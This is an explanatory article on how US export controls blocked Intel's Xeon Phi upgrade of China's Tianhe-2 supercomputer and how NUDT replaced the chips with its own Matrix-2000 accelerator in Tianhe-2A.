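# How US export controls stopped the Xeon Phi upgrade of the Tianhe-2 supercomputer

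## What was the planned upgrade, and why did it need Intel's chips?

Tianhe-2 is a supercomputer at the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou (NSCC-GZ), in southern China. It led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, from June 2013 to June 2016. Most of its speed came from Xeon Phi accelerators, chips for bulk arithmetic made by the American company Intel. Its builders planned to raise its speed to about 100 petaflops in 2015 with Intel's next Xeon Phi, but the US Commerce Department refused Intel an export licence. The builders designed their own accelerator instead, and the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018.

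### The machine of 2013

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, designed Tianhe-2. The 863 Program (a national fund for high-technology research), the province of Guangdong and the city of Guangzhou funded it, according to Intel's June 2013 press release *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org*, which uses the machine's English name. NUDT assembled the system in Changsha and then moved it to NSCC-GZ, on a campus of Sun Yat-sen University.

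Inspur, a large Chinese server manufacturer, made the circuit boards and helped install the system. It delivered the first nodes in early April 2013, and the full machine ran its benchmark about eight weeks later. In *Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer*, Inspur engineer Wu (2015) calls the machine "co-developed" by NUDT and Inspur. Intel credits the design to NUDT alone in its release, so Inspur's role was probably closer to manufacturing and assembly than to design.

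Engineers rate supercomputers by how many floating-point calculations they do per second. One teraflop/s is a trillion calculations per second, and one petaflop/s is a quadrillion (10^15). An ordinary server processor, such as Intel's Xeon, has a dozen or so complex cores that can run any kind of program. An accelerator, or coprocessor, has many simpler cores that apply the same operation to long rows of numbers at once. The Xeon runs the program, sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator and collects the results. This arrangement does a lot of arithmetic for the electricity it uses, but programmers have to rewrite their code for it, and moving data between the two chips takes time.

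A supercomputer's peak performance is a theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can finish in a clock cycle and by the clock rate. The machine could reach it only if no unit ever waited for data. Linpack performance is the speed measured while the computer solves a huge system of linear equations, and TOP500 uses it to rank computers. Tianhe-2 had a peak of 54.9 petaflops and ran Linpack at 33.86 petaflops, or 62% of peak. In *International HPC Activities* (2016), TOP500 editor Jack Dongarra gives 65% for Titan, an American machine with NVIDIA accelerators, and 93% for Japan's K computer, which had no accelerators. Scientific programs run far slower than Linpack, with sustained speeds below 5 to 10% of peak according to Yutong Lu's 2014 NUDT slides, *Scalability-Centric System Design for Large Scale Computing*.

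Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes, each with two 12-core Xeon processors and three 57-core Xeon Phi cards from the generation Intel called Knights Corner. That makes 3,120,000 cores in total, the figure given in TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). The nodes filled 125 cabinets, and the machine drew 17.8 megawatts while running Linpack.

Much of the rest of the machine was Chinese. NUDT designed the TH Express-2 interconnect, which carries data between nodes. It also developed the Kylin Linux operating system and the 4,096 FT-1500 processors in the front end, which handles logins and services. Dongarra, who toured the development site in May 2013, told TOP500 (2013) that the Chinese were "only using Intel for the main compute part".

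### How much of the speed was Intel's

The main compute part is, however, the part that TOP500 ranks, and its dependence on Intel is easy to work out. Lu (2015), in *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application*, gives the peak of one node as 3.431 teraflop/s. A Xeon of the type in Tianhe-2 has a peak of 0.2112, so the two in each node account for 0.422. That leaves 3.009 for the three cards, or 1.003 each. For the whole machine:

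| Part | Number | Peak of each (teraflop/s) | Together (petaflop/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon processors | 32,000 | 0.2112 | 6.8 | 12% |
| Knights Corner cards | 48,000 | 1.003 | 48.1 | 88% |
| Total | 80,000 | | 54.9 | 100% |

Intel's accelerators supplied about 88% of peak performance and its other chips supplied the remaining 12%, so the entire ranked figure depended on one American supplier. That figure excluded the Chinese front-end processors, which at 0.144 teraflop/s each would have added less than 0.6 petaflop/s in total.

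NUDT could not have closed the gap by buying more FT-1500s. By the author's estimate, adding 45 petaflops would have taken more than 310,000 of them and about 20 megawatts, more than all of Tianhe-2 drew. In *Peek into China's Plans for Top Supercomputer Shows No Slowdown*, Hemsoth (2014) reviewed the Chinese processors known to outsiders in March 2014. She thought neither the FT-1500 nor the ShenWei, a 16-core chip used in another Chinese machine, was likely to provide such a jump. She was right about those two chips, but a 260-core ShenWei reached about 3 teraflop/s in a different Chinese supercomputer in 2016.

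Tianhe-2's software also depended on Xeon Phi. NUDT's previous record-holder, Tianhe-1A, had used NVIDIA graphics chips, which Lu's 2014 slides describe as having a "steep learning curve", while Xeon Phi was "relatively easy to get started". By then NUDT had an aerodynamics program running on 7,168 nodes and about 1.4 million cores. Intel had announced a second Xeon Phi generation, Knights Landing, in June 2013, on the day Tianhe-2 took first place, and presented the card version as an "upgrade path" for users of the current coprocessors (Intel, 2013). To use another company's accelerator, NUDT would have needed new compilers and mathematical libraries before its users could run anything on it.

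### The plan for 100 petaflops

In 2012 the Guangzhou centre announced that Tianhe-2 would run at 100 petaflops in 2015, as TechCentral.ie's *100-petaflop supercomputer being built by China* reported. The machine that appeared in June 2013 was about half of the promised computer, two years early. *How much faster can China go?* (Wilkie, 2013) reports that some observers were surprised that NUDT had used Knights Corner instead of waiting for Knights Landing. Lu told Wilkie that China still meant to have a 100-petaflop machine by the end of its five-year plan in 2015, but conceded that this was a tough target.

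Lu's 2014 slides include a timeline of NUDT's supercomputers that starts in 1983, reaches Tianhe-2 in 2013 and ends with a "100PF System" in 2015. The slides don't name a processor for that system, but they do give details of the network, which NUDT could develop without Intel. An improved interconnect, TH Express-2+, raised the rate of each lane from 10 to 14 gigabits a second, roughly doubled the bandwidth that programs got between two nodes (from 6.3 to 12 gigabytes a second) and halved the delay to about one microsecond. Lu says the interconnect family was designed to extend to 100 petaflops.

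The "100 petaflops" cited for the upgrade refers to peak performance, which Lu's 2015 chart lists as "~100". If the upgraded machine had kept the original's ratio of Linpack score to peak, it would have scored about 62 petaflops on the benchmark.

For the accelerator, the best evidence is a talk that Depei Qian of Beihang University and Sun Yat-sen University gave in India in December 2016. Qian (2016), in *China's HPC development in the next 5 years*, dates the approval of the "second phase" of Tianhe-2 to July 2014 and lists its contents:

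- a faster interconnect, which NUDT had completed by the time of the talk;
- more computing nodes, also complete;
- new accelerators in the nodes, with Knights Landing in place of Knights Corner, which was "delayed".

Qian attributes the change of plan to the US embargo. By late 2016, NUDT had finished the two parts of the planned upgrade that did not depend on the new Intel chip.

The name "Tianhe-2A" properly refers to the upgraded machine with Chinese accelerators. TOP500 already used it on its pages for 2015 to 2017, when the system still had its Xeon Phi cards and speed from 2013.

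### Which Intel chips, how many and by when

Several accounts agree with Qian that the original plan was to use Knights Landing. In July 2015, after the licence refusal, Lu showed a conference in Germany a chart of the upgrade that listed "China Accelerator" as the source of its speed. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* compared it with a version already in circulation, which listed the latest Xeon Phi instead. The article wrongly places Tianhe-2 at NUDT instead of in Guangzhou, but its account of the chip matches Qian's slides. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, also gives Knights Landing as the original plan. Hemsoth had guessed this in March 2014, when neither Intel nor NUDT would confirm it.

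In a conflicting account, NUDT planned to buy more of the kinds of Intel chips it already used. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), relaying a story from the website VR World, says the machine would double in size during 2015, to as much as 110 petaflops, with "the very same Intel processors and accelerators". A 2016 article reposted by NLHPC, a Chilean supercomputing laboratory, gives the order as 32,000 more Xeons, of a newer type, and 48,000 more Xeon Phi cards. The 2013 machine had exactly those quantities, and doubling its 54.9 petaflops gives 109.8, which is very likely where the figure of 110 comes from.

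Doubling the old hardware would also have doubled the power use, to around 36 megawatts before cooling. Lu's 2015 chart gives the upgraded machine about 18,000 nodes, an eighth more than before, and about 18 megawatts. The chart shows NUDT's revised plan from after the ban, so it is weaker evidence for the original, but the accelerator was the only change from the earlier version that The Next Platform noticed. Together with the scheme Qian describes, this makes Knights Landing the much more likely choice.

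One Chinese report matches neither version. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *World's Fastest Supercomputer Gets even Faster* (2014), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, appeared in July, the month the second phase won approval. In it, Yuan Xuefeng, the director of NSCC-GZ, said that an upgrade already under way would take the machine from 54 to more than 100 petaflops by early September. A hardware upgrade would follow in 2015, after which Tianhe-2 would run entirely on Chinese chips.

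Tianhe-2 had not reached the promised speed by September 2017, when its peak was still 54.9 petaflops. The summer's work may have been the new interconnect and the extra nodes, with the target for the whole second phase attached to them by mistake. The remark about Chinese chips is harder to explain. NUDT may have had a domestic accelerator in mind before any ban, with Knights Landing as the quicker option, or the reporter may have put a date on a long-term hope. Qian's account deserves more weight because it describes the approved scheme item by item. He was also speaking when Chinese officials had strong reason to stress domestic technology, so he had no obvious reason to invent a plan to buy American chips.

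None of these accounts gives a reliable number of Knights Landing chips. The author's estimate is about 31,000, on the assumption that NUDT removed all the old cards and kept the 32,000 Xeons:

- The Xeons supply 6.8 petaflops, which leaves 93.2 for the accelerators.
- At about 3 teraflop/s a chip, 93.2 petaflops takes roughly 31,000 chips.
- At 3.456 teraflop/s, the most that Dongarra lists for Knights Landing, it takes about 27,000.

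With two chips in each of its 16,000 nodes, the upgraded machine would have had 32,000 chips and a peak speed of about 103 petaflops. The extra nodes in the plan hardly change this figure. NUDT could therefore have nearly doubled the machine's speed with a third fewer accelerators than the 48,000 it already had. Hemsoth assumed that NUDT would replace all 48,000 with chips about three times as fast, and estimated "a tick over 100 petaflops", but that many chips would have given about 150 petaflops.

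Sources from before the ban all point to 2015 for the upgrade, and The Next Platform puts it at the end of that year. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives 2016 as the date, with the upgrade waiting until Knights Landing became available. The two dates may be only weeks apart, because a machine that NUDT finished in December 2015 would have missed that November's TOP500 list and first appeared in June 2016. Either date depended on Intel releasing a chip that was not yet on sale when the plan was approved, and on Intel getting permission to ship it to Guangzhou.

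## How did US export rules stop the shipment?

The US Commerce Department stopped the shipment by notifying Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for the chips. Intel applied, and the department refused. The notice came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations apply to most American commercial goods. BIS sent the notice six months before the department published any rule about Tianhe-2. In February 2015 the government also put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export specified American goods without a licence.

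### From the August notice to the April headlines

The notice came a month after the "second phase" of Tianhe-2 won approval in China, if Qian's date of July 2014 is right. In a statement quoted in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, Intel said the notice required it to get a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for "specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects" with Inspur, the manufacturer that had made Tianhe-2's circuit boards. Intel did not name Tianhe-2 or Knights Landing in the statement. But its spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, discussed the Tianhe machines in an interview for Xinhua's *Experts blast US for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015), and said that Intel sold its chips to Inspur and not directly to the Chinese centres.

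Intel stopped shipping immediately and applied for the licence, although Mulloy told Xinhua, "We don't believe the license was necessary." The licence was refused in late autumn 2014, according to China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*, a digest of a Wall Street Journal report.

The Entity List rule followed on 18 February 2015 but went almost unnoticed until the website VR World reported it on 7 April. The next day, Cavalotti (2015) shared the story with a mailing list for people who build computing clusters, in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers*. By 9 April, the Wall Street Journal had reported Intel's confirmation in *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* (Clark, 2015). According to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*, an employee of the Guangzhou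 centre told a reporter, "We are not very clear on this situation."

Because both measures became news in the same week, press accounts tended to merge them. The Register described the refusal as "formalized on February 18". A Chinese trade paper dated the refusal to a Commerce announcement of 9 April; the blog *中国芯片产业现状* ("The State of China's Chip Industry") reprints its article along with much other Chinese coverage from that month. In fact Intel had lost its application months before the listing, so the listing can't have caused the refusal. The two measures also differed in scope:

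| | Notice to Intel, August 2014 | Entity List rule, February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed a licence | Intel | Every exporter |
| For which goods | Xeon and Xeon Phi chips | All items subject to the regulations |
| For which recipients | Specific supercomputer projects with Inspur | NUDT and three supercomputer centres |
| How applications fared | Refused in late 2014 | Case-by-case review |

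The listing therefore mattered mostly for suppliers other than Intel. AMD, also an American company, had needed a licence since February to send the four institutions anything subject to the regulations. Even so, Zhang Yunquan, a supercomputing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the newspaper Global Times on 14 April that NUDT could still use another foreign company's products for the upgrade, such as AMD's graphics processors, unless the US government widened the ban.

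CIO noted that Inspur was not on the list. Buying through Inspur still would not have helped NUDT, because the new requirement applied whenever one of the four was the purchaser, a consignee or the end-user.

### Why an off-the-shelf chip could need a licence

Some goods need an export licence for certain destinations because of what they are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists these goods in its Commerce Control List. Part 744 of the export regulations adds licence requirements that depend on who will use the goods and for what purpose. These can apply even to ordinary products such as server processors. BIS's *Control Policy* gives the text of Part 744 as of 1 January 2015.

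Section 744.2 requires a licence to export any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that someone will use it, directly or indirectly, in "nuclear explosive activities". That term covers research on a nuclear explosive device as well as its design, manufacture, testing and maintenance, so modelling a warhead on a computer would count even without a test explosion. The section exempts some countries, but not China.

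A footnote explains that the definition of the exporter's knowledge "encompasses more than positive knowledge" because it also includes having reason to know. Engadget's *Intel can't sell chips to China* (2015) took nearly the opposite meaning from the phrase, that officials must have "more than positive knowledge" of a nuclear use.

Paragraph (b) of the same section lets BIS require a licence without showing that the exporter knew anything. BIS can inform a single company that a particular export, or particular goods for a particular end-user, need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in nuclear activities or diversion to them. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, and BIS must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days. Once notified, the exporter must halt even goods already in transit until it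 has a licence.

Intel's account fits this procedure well, because one company received a notice about named products for specific projects and stopped shipping at once. Intel did not say which section BIS had used, and several other sections of Part 744 give BIS the same power. Section 744.2 is the most likely, because the government cited it against Tianhe-2 the following February.

Section 744.17 is the other rule that could plausibly have stopped the shipment. It requires a licence for microprocessors of 5 gigaflop/s (five billion calculations a second) or more if they are for a military use or a military user in China and certain other countries. The Xeons in Tianhe-2 were about 40 times that fast. A military user can be a country's armed services or any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses. NUDT seems to fit that definition because it is a military university. The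 Guangzhou centre fits less clearly because it belongs to the city government. The January 2015 wording of this section dates from December 2014, so an August notice would have relied on an earlier version.

The choice of section matters because the two have different standards for deciding applications. Under 744.17 there is a presumption of denial. Under 744.2 officials weigh a list of factors, including:

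- how significant the item is for nuclear purposes;
- what assurances the buyer gives against nuclear use;
- whether the government has already refused a licence for the same end-user;
- intelligence about the importing country's nuclear intentions.

An ordinary commercial buyer in China probably needed no licence for these chips. Mulloy described them to Xinhua as "off-the-shelf products that are available worldwide", and BIS would have had little reason to send Intel a special notice if every sale to China already required a licence. Section 744.17 also provides that the military rule overrides any "No License Required" status a sale would otherwise have, which would be pointless if fast processors always needed a licence.

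Yutong Lu, the chief designer of Tianhe-2, said at a forum in Beijing on 19 April 2015 that the Tianhe project had obtained the US government's permission when it bought its earlier Intel processors. The Chinese word she used, *xuke*, can mean a formal licence or simply consent. If she meant a licence, NUDT's military status would be the obvious reason for it, and Mulloy's view that Intel didn't need one in 2014 would look weaker. Her statement would still be weak evidence about sales to civilian companies.

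### What the February rule did

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added eleven names. Four were Chinese: NUDT and the National Supercomputing Centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The other seven were people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that the committee accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a designated terrorist organisation.

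All eleven went on the list under section 744.11, which covers conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can list an organisation on much less than proof. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has engaged in such conduct or poses a significant risk of doing so.

The section gives five examples of such conduct, and the committee relied on two of them for the whole group. One is support for terrorism, which plainly refers to the Haqqani cases. The other is conduct that poses a risk of violating the export regulations. This fits the complaint against NUDT, which had used American processors and boards to build computers that the committee linked to nuclear weapons work. Section 744.2 requires a licence for that use.

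BIS gave no advance warning and took no public comments because, it said, organisations that knew a listing was coming could rush their purchases or set up aliases. The concern about aliases was reasonable in NUDT's case. In June 2019 BIS added four that the university had used since its listing, according to a client note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *五家超级计算机领域的中国企业/机构被美国列入实体名单* (2019).

The committee set case-by-case review for the four Chinese institutions, whose entries in the rule read "Case-by-case basis", and a presumption of denial for the seven Haqqani-related names. Case-by-case review is milder than the ban that most reports described. Some reports, including Xinhua's, said the four institutions were on a "Denial List". Clark quoted the rule as saying that licences are "usually subject to a policy of denial", but those words come from a background paragraph about the Entity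 List in general.

The milder wording may have made little difference for processors. When more than one section of Part 744 applies to a buyer, officials review the application under all of them. An application to export a fast microprocessor to NUDT would probably have faced the presumption of denial in 744.17 whatever the university's Entity List entry said, and the 2014 refusal would have counted against it under 744.2. Case-by-case review was more useful to companies selling the centres laboratory equipment or office software. "Ban" is therefore a fair description of the rule's effect on the upgrade, though not of its text.

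Penny Pritzker, the US Commerce Secretary, said the institutions could appeal to her department, according to an article from the Chinese portal NetEase that *中国芯片产业现状* also reprints. A listed organisation can request its own removal in writing at any time, but the request goes back to the same committee, where a single member can block it.

### The nuclear allegation

The committee made its public case against the two computers in one sentence, which said that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It did not identify who believed this, which programs the machines had run, or when. The committee did not answer The Register's questions about its reasons, and Engadget's writer found no mention of tangible proof.

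There may be secret evidence that outsiders cannot judge. In the same document, in a passage about removals from the list, BIS explains that the committee uses classified information that it cannot publish.

The allegation is plausible. Governments use supercomputers in weapons research, and China, which has announced no nuclear test since 1996, has an obvious use for simulation. The machine's designers also work for the armed forces. China News Service introduced Lu as a professor at the "Chinese People's Liberation Army" National University of Defense Technology. These facts show that the Chinese military could have used Tianhe-2 for warhead research, but they aren't evidence that anyone did.

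The Guangzhou centre denied the accusation on 16 or 17 April (Chinese reports differ on the date). It described itself as a self-financing public institution under the city government, open to users from China and abroad, and said it was simply a customer and NUDT its contractor. NUDT had won the contract in March 2012.

The centre also pointed out that it had hosted American guests. On 5 November 2014, around the time the US government was deciding on Intel's application, foreign experts met there to discuss using Tianhe-2 for problems in climate, energy and health. They included Dongarra and William Harrod, who ran advanced computing research at the US Department of Energy, one of the departments on the committee.

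Other Chinese accounts describe the civilian work in more detail. German scientists used Tianhe-2 to simulate the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, and American scientists used it to study how drugs act against HIV. According to Clark, the designers have said the machine is mostly used for scientific projects such as genome research. I expect a machine this size would have many civilian users even if the military also used it, so the civilian work doesn't rule out military use.

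Zhang made a better argument. He told Global Times that the operating rules of civilian centres forbid military nuclear weapons programs, and that running one there would carry a very high risk of leaks. A weapons laboratory would be reluctant to put its most secret code on a computer it shared with foreign scientists. But the argument is weaker for the months in 2013 when NUDT had Tianhe-2 on its own premises in Changsha, and a rule against such work doesn't prove that nobody broke it.

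The denials also did not cover everything the US had alleged. The centre and the Chinese press both took the accusation to mean simulating nuclear explosions, but the legal term also covers research on a weapon's components and its maintenance. Some of that work might need far less secrecy than a full simulation of a detonation.

Lu called the nuclear claim a pretext. Zhang thought the real reason was Tianhe-2's four consecutive first places on the TOP500 list and the prospect of several more after the upgrade. Dongarra told Xinhua that the US government was "trying to stop the spread of high performance computer systems in China". The timing fits both these motives and the official one, because an upgrade to 100 petaflops would have made the machine more useful for weapons research and harder to beat in the rankings.

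The rebuttals in the Chinese coverage came from the centre and from scientists, not from a ministry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology didn't immediately respond to Clark's request for comment.

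## What replaced the Intel chips, and how late was the upgrade?

NUDT replaced Intel's accelerators with the Matrix-2000, a chip it designed itself. Tianhe-2A first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018, two and a half years after the original target of late 2015. Intel's Knights Landing was also late, so the licence refusal probably caused only a year and a half to two years of that delay.

### The "China Accelerator"

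When Lu showed her chart with the "China Accelerator" in Frankfurt in July 2015, she also said the upgrade would come within the next year instead of by the end of 2015, according to The Next Platform.

The chip was a digital signal processor (DSP), which does repetitive arithmetic on streams of data, such as radar signals. Supercomputers had rarely used DSPs, partly because most handled only 32-bit numbers, while scientific simulation usually needs the precision of 64-bit numbers. NUDT's version would handle both. Lu said NUDT had worked with DSPs for years, which may be why it chose one over a graphics processor.

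Lu's slides from 2015 give detailed targets, and NUDT came close to most of them:

| | Target in 2015 | Tianhe-2A as built |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | about 100 petaflops | 94.97 petaflops, later 100.68 |
| Nodes | about 18,000 | 17,792 |
| Power | about 18 megawatts | 18.5 megawatts |
| Main memory | about 3 petabytes | 3.4 petabytes |
| File storage | about 30 petabytes | 19 petabytes |
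| Peak of each accelerator | about 2.4 teraflop/s | 2.4576 teraflop/s |
| Power of each accelerator | about 200 watts | up to 240 watts |
| Memory of each accelerator | 32 to 64 GB, high-bandwidth | 64 GB, ordinary DDR4 |
| Date | 2016 | on the TOP500 list in June 2018 |

### How Matrix-2000 works

NUDT revealed the finished chip at a conference in Guangzhou in September 2017. Dongarra attended and wrote a report, which HPCwire (2017) quotes at length. The chip's peak speed follows from its layout:

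1. Each core has two vector units, circuits that apply one operation to several numbers at once. A unit is 256 bits wide, so it holds four 64-bit numbers.
2. In one clock cycle, a unit can do a multiplication and an addition on each of the four, which makes eight operations. The two units together do 16.
3. A group of 32 cores forms a "supernode", and the chip has four supernodes.
4. The clock runs at 1.2 GHz, or 1.2 billion cycles a second.

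Multiplying these gives 4 × 32 × 16 × 1.2 billion operations a second, or 2.4576 teraflop/s. Each node still has two Xeons, but two of these chips replace its three Xeon Phi cards.

The table compares Matrix-2000 with the Knights Corner card in Tianhe-2 and with the 7250, the Knights Landing model used in several of the largest Xeon Phi machines. The author calculated the bandwidth figure for Matrix-2000 from its eight memory channels.

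| | Knights Corner | Knights Landing | Matrix-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 57 | 68 | 128 |
| Peak (teraflop/s) | 1.003 | 3.046 | 2.458 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 270 | 215 | 240 |
| Peak gigaflop/s per watt | 3.7 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Memory | 8 GB, graphics type | 16 GB in the package, plus DDR4 | 64 GB, DDR4 |
| Fastest memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 320 | over 400 | 154 |

Dongarra judged Matrix-2000 to be at "about the same level of performance" as Knights Landing. That is a little generous, since Matrix-2000 reached 81% of the peak performance of the Knights Landing 7250 and used more power. It was still almost two and a half times as fast as the card it replaced.

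Its memory was a bigger weakness. Lu had planned to use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, but the finished chip used DDR4, ordinary server memory. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) attributes the change to the difficulty and expense of making stacked memory. DDR4 gave each accelerator as much capacity as Lu had hoped for, but delivered data at less than half the speed of a single Knights Corner card.

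For a whole node, accelerator memory bandwidth fell from 960 to about 307 gigabytes a second, while peak performance rose by 56%. The lower bandwidth has little effect on Linpack, which reuses each number many times after loading it. Many scientific programs don't reuse data this much, and some could have run more slowly on the new accelerators than on the old ones.

### A new set of programming tools

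The new cores used a different instruction set from Xeon Phi, so NUDT needed a driver and a small Linux-based operating system for them, as well as the new compiler and mathematical libraries. The Next Platform's July 2015 article on the chip's design described the software as a bigger question than the hardware and expected a "possibly profoundly painful" process of adapting applications.

Programmers could use the chip through two standards, OpenMP and OpenCL. With OpenMP, they mark loops in an ordinary program for the compiler to spread over many cores. With OpenCL, they write the heavy calculations as separate small programs, called kernels, which the main processor sends to the accelerator. Both standards are meant to let the same code run on different makers' chips, but each chip needs its own implementation of them.

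*MOCL* (2018) describes how researchers from NUDT and Lancaster University built a version of OpenCL for the Matrix-2000. Existing versions mainly targeted ordinary processors and graphics chips, and none worked on the Matrix-2000. An OpenCL kernel divides its work into groups of small tasks. A graphics chip has hundreds of cores and runs the tasks in a group side by side, but a Matrix-2000 supernode has only 32 cores, so the new compiler turns each group into a loop that runs on one core.

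The team tested the system on 70 benchmark programs and found that kernels written for graphics chips often needed changes to run fast. Such kernels typically copy data into a small, fast memory on the chip before working on it. Matrix-2000 has no such memory, so its OpenCL system sets aside part of the main memory instead, and the copying only wastes time. Four programs ran 1.3 times as fast on average, and up to 2.4 times as fast, after the researchers removed the copying. Tianhe-2's users had spent years adapting aerodynamics and genetics programs to Xeon Phi. Those programs are far more complex than the benchmarks, so they probably needed more work.

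According to the paper, NUDT had installed the OpenCL system on Tianhe-2A by early 2018, and it was "ready to be made available to the public". The largest test in the paper used 256 nodes, about 1.4% of the machine.

### From a 2016 target to a 2018 listing

The 2016 date passed without an upgrade. According to a 2016 press article reposted by NLHPC, the upgraded machine was expected to debut that June with cards from Phytium, another Chinese chip designer. The June 2016 TOP500 list still had the old Tianhe-2, now in second place behind Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese computer.

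By the September 2017 conference, NUDT had completed about a quarter of the upgrade. According to Dongarra, it expected the whole machine to work by November, while insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017) gives only "in the coming months". The November list from TOP500 (2017) still has the old entry. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (孙, 袁 and colleagues, 2018), a Chinese ranking of the country's fastest computers, dates the upgraded system to 2017. NUDT may therefore have installed the last accelerators around the end of that year, too late for the November list.

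In June 2018 Tianhe-2A finally appeared with a Linpack score of 61.44 petaflops, 81% higher than before, while using less than 4% more power. It still fell from second place to fourth because two new American computers had overtaken it (TOP500, 2018). It stayed in the top ten until June 2023 and was still 31st in June 2025 (TOP500 site record).

The Linpack score was 61% of peak, almost the same ratio as in 2013. In September 2017, Feldman had thought the machine might reach 70 or 80 petaflops at most. The Next Platform calculated that energy efficiency had risen from 1.9 to 5.3 gigaflops per watt, but its first figure uses the Linpack score and its second uses peak performance. Using Linpack for both, efficiency rose from 1.9 to 3.3 gigaflops per watt.

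The peak figure rose from 94.97 petaflops in NUDT's September 2017 announcement to 100.68 petaflops in the June 2018 list (TOP500, 2018). The first figure is exactly the total for 17,792 nodes with two Xeons and two 1.2 GHz accelerators each. The number of cores, 4,981,760, was the same in June 2018, so NUDT had not added chips. TOP500 gives no reason for the increase. If the Xeons' share was unchanged, the accelerators would need to run at about 1.28 GHz to reach the new figure. NUDT may have raised the clock to that speed to get past 100 petaflops, but this is a guess.

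The lower figure may be partly due to the old Xeons. In one of its two articles on Lu's talk, The Next Platform expected the upgrade to use newer "Haswell" Xeons, which do twice as much arithmetic per cycle. The author estimated that 18,000 nodes with two 2.4-teraflop/s accelerators each would have reached about 102 petaflops with Haswell chips of the same size and clock speed, but only 94 with the processors from 2013.

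### Would Knights Landing have come on time?

The ban alone does not explain the delay, because the upgrade also depended on when Intel could deliver. In 2014 Intel expected Knights Landing to power systems in the second half of 2015, according to an announcement reposted by the website ShareCG. At the Frankfurt conference in July 2015, Intel still promised the first commercial shipments before the end of the year.

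Intel's Knights Landing chip was not ready for large orders in 2015. The Next Platform (2015) reported that only three sites had large pre-production systems that November: the French atomic energy commission, Sandia National Laboratories and the computer maker Cray, which was preparing two machines for American laboratories. The article estimates that the two Cray machines and the French one would need about 27,000 chips in total, with most deliveries in 2016 and 2017. The Tianhe-2 upgrade alone would have needed about 31,000, according to an earlier estimate by the same writer. Intel therefore could not have supplied NUDT in time for a 100-petaflop machine in 2015, with or without a licence.

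Intel's dates for general sale also slipped. *Intel @ SC15* (Smith, 2015) gives the first quarter of 2016, but Intel officially launched the chip on 20 June 2016, when it was shipping in volume to computer makers (Feldman, 2016, *Intel Takes on NVIDIA with Knights Landing Launch*). Early customers had been receiving chips for six months, and Intel counted more than 100,000 sold or on order, according to eWeek (2016). HotHardware's *Intel’s 72-Core Xeon Phi Processor Boasts AI And Machine Learning Mastery* puts widespread availability in September. In November 2016, two of the TOP500's top ten computers used Knights Landing.

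NUDT could plausibly have been in that November list with them, in which case the refusal delayed the upgrade by about a year and a half. It might even have made the June 2016 list as a favoured early customer, which would make the delay two years. In 2013 Tianhe-2 had run its benchmark before Intel officially released the Xeon Phi model inside it.

The Tianhe-2 upgrade would have used the coprocessor version of Knights Landing, a plug-in card, but most buyers preferred the version that fits in a socket and runs a computer by itself. Charles Wuischpard, who ran Intel's supercomputing business, said in November 2015 that he expected the need for coprocessors to diminish. *Intel Discontinues Xeon Phi 7200-Series ‘Knights Landing’ Coprocessor Cards* (Shilov, 2017) reports that Intel discontinued the cards on 24 August 2017 without ever putting them on general sale. Only close partners had received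 them, for software development.

If Intel had cancelled the card anyway, NUDT would have needed new circuit boards for the socketed chip. Shilov points out that two of these chips cannot work as a pair on one board, so each would have had to be a separate node. The redesign would have taken time, so in that case the refusal would account for less of the delay.

The cancellation may have been partly a result of the ban, however. Intel told reporters in 2016 that it had shipped "tens of thousands" of Knights Corner chips, and Tianhe-2 alone contained 48,000, so NUDT must have been by far the largest customer for the old cards. An order for another 31,000 would have given Intel a good reason to finish the new cards, so the estimate of a year and a half to two years still seems about right.

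Neither form of Knights Landing lasted long. In July 2018, a month after Tianhe-2A's debut, Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2018) set 31 August as the last day to order the socketed processors, citing a shift in demand to other Intel products.

### When did NUDT start work on the chip?

Dongarra wrote that NUDT took "about two years" after the embargo to design and build the replacement, and called the result impressive. But The Next Platform had argued in July 2015 that if NUDT expected to install the chips within a year, it must have started work well before the ban and had probably already made some for testing.

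Both accounts have some merit. Lu showed a design with a speed, a power budget and a software plan only eleven months after BIS sent its notice to Intel. In July 2014, a month before the notice, Yuan, the director of the Guangzhou centre, had talked of a machine with only Chinese chips. Some kind of DSP project was probably under way by then.

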